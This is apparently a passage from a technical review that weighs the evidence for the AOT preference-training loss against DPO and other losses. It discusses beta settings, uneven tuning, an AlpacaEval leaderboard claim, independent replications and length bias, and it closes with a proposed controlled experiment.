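Using $\beta = 0.01$ for every method does not make the comparison even, because $\beta$ affects each method differently. For DPO, Hugging Face gave a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5 in its 2024 documentation, so 0.01 is a tenth of the lowest usual value. In Hugging Face's version of IPO, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the target gap from 2 to 100. For KTO, a low $\beta$ removes much of what distinguishes the method, because a chosen response 100 units below the reference point still gets 79% of the full weight at $\beta = 0.01$.

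The sweep partly addresses this objection. It tested every method at higher values, including those that Hugging Face recommends for DPO, and lower values generally scored better. But it does not show that 0.01 was the best setting for each method. That value lies at the low end of the range, and if a method's score was still rising as $\beta$ fell to 0.01, an even lower $\beta$ might have done better. DPO could gain the most from a lower $\beta$, because unpaired AOT may already drift further from the reference model at the same $\beta$. A DPO run at 0.003, for example, might drift as far as AOT and close some of the gap in score.

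Other settings could matter as much as $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.01, DPO and both versions of AOT give almost equal weight to every pair until the log-ratio differences reach tens of units, so the three methods should produce nearly identical models early in training. The large gap on Merlinite must then arise later in training or from something else that differed between the runs. Batch size could explain it, since Melnyk and colleagues found that larger batches raised AOT's score and do not state whether DPO used the same size. The learning rate could too, because a rate that suits one loss can be too low for another.

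AOT also received more tuning than its competitors. The researchers tried several batch sizes, three penalties and two kinds of sorting for AOT, but report only the $\beta$ sweep for the other methods. They compared most of these settings on the same AlpacaEval questions used for the final results. Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If three settings were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Unpaired AOT's mean over four repeated runs is only 0.3 points below its original score, which suggests little inflation of this kind. But those runs used the same questions, so we can't tell from them whether the chosen settings would work as well on other questions.

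A fairer comparison would tune $\beta$ and the learning rate separately for each method, keep the batch size the same, and choose the settings on questions that are not in the final test.

### Was it the best 7B model?

In the June 2024 version of the paper, Melnyk and colleagues conclude that AOT produced "one of the best 7B models" on AlpacaEval, although an appendix calls it the best. In the NeurIPS version, they call it "the best 7B model to date" in the conclusion too.

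Both versions include the same snapshot of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, from 22 May 2024, and it contradicts the stronger claim. The leaderboard gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate. The latter corrects for answer length because, as Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* cautions, the judges may favour longer answers.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
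| Storm-7B with beam search | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Storm-7B | 48.9 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3-8B with SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 |
| Mistral-7B with SPPO and ExPO | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Merlinite-7B with AOT | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 30.9 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B with SPPO | 30.5 | 32.2 |

SimPO and SPPO are other preference-training methods, and ExPO extrapolates a trained model's weights. Storm-7B leads the AOT model by 17.2 points on the length-controlled measure and 22.6 on the raw one. Mistral-7B with SPPO and ExPO is also slightly ahead of the AOT model on the first measure and well ahead on the second. The SimPO model has 8 billion parameters, but it belongs in the comparison by Melnyk and colleagues' definition, since their experiments count Llama-3-8B as part of the 7B family. The earlier wording, "one of the best", is defensible. In the same snapshot, the AOT model scored slightly higher than Mixtral-8x22B,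 a much larger model, which is a more impressive result.

It is also unclear which AOT model the leaderboard lists. The appendix identifies it as the unpaired version, which has a raw win rate of 31.3 in the main results, but the leaderboard entry has 29.9, the same as the paired version. The caption's 83% gain over the original 17.1 matches the 31.3. The entry may be the paired model or a second evaluation of the unpaired one.

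Lecture slides from December 2024 on the work of Melnyk and colleagues repeat the Merlinite results but omit the leaderboard claim. A high leaderboard rank would be weak evidence for the loss function anyway, because the listed models differ in base model and training data as well as training method.

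## Do the gains hold up outside the original paper?

Hardly anyone outside the original team has published a test of AOT. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a poster, but conference reviewers do not normally rerun experiments. Only two independent papers with scores for both AOT and DPO turned up in arXiv searches for AOT as a baseline, comparisons of TRL's loss options, and work on stochastic dominance or unpaired preference data. Both concern chat models. A third group, Zhu and colleagues, combined AOT with their own method, but they may in effect have run DPO instead.

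### Two independent tests

Li and colleagues, who developed the token-weighting method OTPO, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 16 losses. They took about 9,100 prompts from HelpSteer2, sampled ten responses to each from the model, and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They chose $\beta = 0.01$ from three candidates by training with DPO, then used that value and the same learning rate for every loss except SimPO, so AOT ran at settings that suited DPO.

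*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) ran the other test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It trained the model with eight losses for three epochs, with a batch size of 8. The paper mostly used standard or recommended settings for existing methods, and it does not name the training data.

Both groups used AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Li and colleagues compared their models with GPT-4 Preview, while Yao and colleagues compared theirs with the older and weaker text-davinci-003, so scores from one test can't be compared with scores from the other.

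| Test | Before training | DPO | AOT | AOT minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 22.92 | 27.91 | 28.55 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, raw | 22.57 | 27.45 | 27.83 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, length-controlled | 16.39 | 15.02 | 14.96 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, raw | 32.92 | 34.41 | 35.92 | 1.51 |

AOT's raw leads amount to about 3 and 12 of the 805 questions, and neither is distinguishable from zero. With GPT-4 as the judge, the original paper reported leads on Merlinite of 2.5 and 3.9 points. Neither group says whether it ran the paired or the unpaired version.

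Yao and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for each model. A 36% win rate over 805 win-or-lose verdicts would give the same figure, so it probably reflects only the choice of questions, not variation between training runs. AOT had no advantage in length-controlled score. Yao and colleagues argue that it suits small models because comparing whole distributions smooths out noisy gradients, but they did not measure gradient noise, and AOT had at most eight pairs to sort at a time. AOT had the best combined result on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, mainly because of its writing scores. Only APO-hinge-zero, one of their own losses, raised the length-controlled score above that of the untrained model.

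The Llama test was unlikely to reveal a difference between AOT and DPO. With about 9,100 pairs and 128 pairs per update, training lasted only 71 updates. Li and colleagues report that reward differences within pairs clustered around 0.1 after DPO training. If the Llama-3-8B run was typical, the logistic weights stayed within about 5% of their starting value, so it made almost no difference which responses the loss compared. The 0.64-point gap is therefore probably mostly noise. A longer run, or one with a larger learning rate, would have been a better test of sorting.

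The rest of their results give reason not to read much into any one ranking. AOT tied for sixth among 16 losses, 14 of which scored between 26.8 and 29.2 on the length-controlled measure. IPO came last with 25.0, although it had come closest to AOT in the four-run comparison on Merlinite and both experiments used $\beta = 0.01$.

Nobody seems to have retested AOT on unpaired data, where the case for it is strongest. Takahashi and colleagues ran an experiment with one labelled response per prompt, which would have suited AOT, but they didn't include it.

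### How much a single setting can decide

Comparisons of other losses show how much a ranking can depend on $\beta$. The most extreme example is from *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, in which Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter speech model, to prefer human recordings to its own output. They used four losses, each with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, and measured the word error rate, which is higher when speech is harder to understand.

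The untrained model had an error rate of 3.87%. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's error rate from 4.59% to 29.78%, and that of WPO, a reweighted form of DPO, from 4.81% to 25.57%. On another test set, DPO's error rate rose from 6.33% to 63.02%. But APO-zero and NCA, two losses that treat the chosen and rejected scores separately, stayed between 3.67% and 3.77% at both settings. DPO was about one point behind them at $\beta = 0.1$ and 26 points behind at 0.01, so the gap a researcher finds depends heavily on which $\beta$ they test. Vu and colleagues conclude that losses with the same $\beta$ do not necessarily update the model equally strongly.

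They did not test AOT, but it could well fail in the same way. Its loss, like DPO's, does not prevent chosen responses from losing probability. In their experiment, DPO made every human recording they checked less likely, whereas APO-zero made 99.8% of them more likely at the higher $\beta$. DPO broke down at $\beta = 0.01$, the value Hugging Face lists for reproducing AOT. Lost probability is not a reliable sign of damage, though. APO-zero at $\beta = 0.01$ lowered the probability of the model's original outputs even more than WPO did, and the model's speech remained intelligible.

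The speech result probably exaggerates the problem for a comparison of AOT with DPO, because AOT is much more similar to DPO than NCA is, and AOT and DPO start training identically.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the base model. When Takahashi and colleagues trained DPO on pairs and KTO on the same responses unpaired, DPO led KTO by 4.2 points on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but trailed it by 2.7 on the Llama model of the same size. The spread between seeds was at most 0.2 points for these four scores, so chance in training does not explain the reversal.

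None of these groups tuned every loss separately. Tang and colleagues came closer. When they gave each of six pairwise losses its own $\beta$, most of the differences between the losses disappeared. No such study includes AOT. Until one does, a lead of two to four points at a single $\beta$ is weak evidence that a loss is better, because changing $\beta$ or the base model can produce a gap of that size. The 8.9-point lead in the repeated Merlinite runs is harder to explain that way, but those runs also used only one base model and one $\beta$.

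### Length, judges and the value of AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's judges prefer longer answers, and this preference can outweigh the differences between training methods. One of the losses that Li and colleagues tried, LR-DPO, adds a length penalty to DPO and produced answers 15% shorter than DPO's. Its raw win rate was 4.9 points below DPO's, and training appeared not to have improved the model at all, since it scored 22.5% afterward and 22.6% before. When the win rates were adjusted for length, LR-DPO was 0.3 points ahead of DPO.

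Length control works by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In outline,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = a_{\text{model}} + c_{\text{question}} + g(\text{length difference}), \qquad g(0) = 0.$$

The first term measures how good the model is, the second adjusts for the question, and the third measures how much the judge rewards extra length. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability of winning when $g$ is set to zero, as if both answers were equally long. Suppose the first two terms add up to −0.2 for some question and the extra length adds 0.6. The predicted chance of winning is then 60%, but it falls to 45% at equal length.

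Yao and colleagues cite figures from Dubois and colleagues, who introduced the correction in 2024. The correction raised the benchmark's correlation with human judgements from 0.93 to 0.98, but changing the length of answers can still raise a score by about a third as much as before. A high correlation across models of very different ability also does not show that the benchmark can distinguish two versions of one model whose scores are two points apart.

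The correction also does not remove other biases. Language-model judges can favour answers that contain lists, or the answer presented first, so a training method that teaches a model to write more lists could raise the model's score without improving the content.

Length matters for AOT because Melnyk and colleagues compared the methods on raw win rates, which don't correct for it. The AOT model on the leaderboard has a higher length-controlled score than raw score, so its wins over GPT-4 were not due to length. But the DPO model has no length-controlled score, so it is unknown how much of AOT's lead over DPO would remain after the correction. In Yao and colleagues' test, the correction eliminated a raw lead of 1.5 points.

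The judge can also change the result, as it did when IPO's lead over DPO differed greatly between GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. Scores on the same benchmark differ between laboratories even when the model is not trained further. Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training had a length-controlled score of 22.9 in Li and colleagues' experiments and 24.6 in those of Sun and colleagues, possibly because the two groups generated the answers differently. Comparing an AOT score from one paper with a DPO score from another would therefore be pointless when the expected gap is only a point or two.

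AlpacaEval is a poor measure of overall ability today. In the original version, where the opponent is text-davinci-003, larger models win about 90% of comparisons, which leaves little room for improvement. In the later version, Sun and colleagues used two rounds of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses to raise its raw win rate against GPT-4 Preview from 24.5% to 50.6%, and its length-controlled rate rose to 44.5%. These results show that the 8-billion-parameter model became much better at writing answers that the judge prefers, but not that it had nearly caught up with GPT-4.

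Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, and it remains a way to compare losses on the same small model with few resources. These comparisons need length control and repeated runs, and even then they can't detect small differences.

### Use in industry and software

Mroueh reported industrial use of AOT in a NeurIPS talk, but the talk's abstract does not name a model, a customer or a result. Public documentation for Granite, IBM's family of language models, does not appear to mention AOT. IBM may well use the method internally, but outsiders cannot check any gains.

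Inclusion in TRL is also weak evidence of quality. Hugging Face lists 15 loss options for its DPO trainer, including both versions of AOT, but reports no benchmark scores for either version. The trainer also handles models that take image input, so testing AOT beyond text chat should require little new code. Academic interest has so far been mostly theoretical. For example, *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) presents AOT's two dominance requirements as an application of optimal transport.

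### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would change only how the loss matches chosen responses with rejected ones. Every method would use the logistic penalty, the same preference pairs and 128 pairs per update:

| Method | Which values the loss compares |
|---|---|
| DPO | The two responses in each original pair |
| Random matching | Each chosen response with a random rejected one |
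| Unpaired AOT, groups of 8, 32 and 128 | Chosen and rejected log-ratios of the same rank within the group |
| Paired AOT, groups of 128 | Policy and reference margins of the same rank |

Holding the total at 128 separates the effect of sorting from the effect of a larger batch, though the larger groups would require sorting across GPUs. Running AOT with groups of one should give the same results as DPO, so it is a useful check on the code.

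The experiment should include at least two base models from different families. Each of the six methods would get its own search over, say, five values of $\beta$ from 0.003 to 0.3 and three learning rates, using questions that are not in the final test. With two base models, the search would take 180 training runs. Training each method at its best setting with ten more seeds on each model would add 120. At about an hour per run, as in the original experiments, training would take 12 or 13 days on eight H100s.

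AlpacaEval's 805 questions would not be enough for the final comparison. Suppose two models get different verdicts on 30% of questions and a method's score varies by 1.5 points between seeds. With 805 questions and five seeds, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 6 points. With 6,000 questions and ten seeds, it would have the same chance of detecting a lead of about 2.7 points, or around 2 points if results were averaged over both base models.

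Several judges from different developers should score the answers, with a separate length correction for each. These should be judges that did not label the training data. Researchers should also record how far each policy has moved from the reference model, since one method might do better only because it moved further.

The possible results point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
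|---|---|
| All six methods score the same after tuning | AOT's original lead came from its settings or from chance |
| Random matching does as well as AOT, and both beat DPO | Breaking up the pairs helps, but comparing quantiles adds nothing |
| AOT beats random matching, and its lead grows with the group size | Comparing quantiles helps |
| AOT beats random matching, but the group size makes no difference | Rough matching by log-ratio is enough, and approximating full dominance more closely adds nothing |
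| AOT's lead disappears with length control | AOT produces longer answers, not better ones |
| AOT leads with only one judge | AOT's answers fit that judge's biases |

If AOT beat random matching, sorting responses by their number of tokens instead of their log-ratios would be a worthwhile further control. If this worked as well as AOT, the benefit would come from comparing responses of similar length.

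AOT needs a separate test on unpaired data against KTO, BCO and RDRO, the natural alternatives, with each method tuned separately. Researchers should run the comparison once with the same mixture of prompts in the chosen and rejected pools and once with different mixtures. If AOT did well only when the mixtures matched, the next step would be to add BCO's prompt weights to AOT's quantiles and repeat the comparison with different mixtures.
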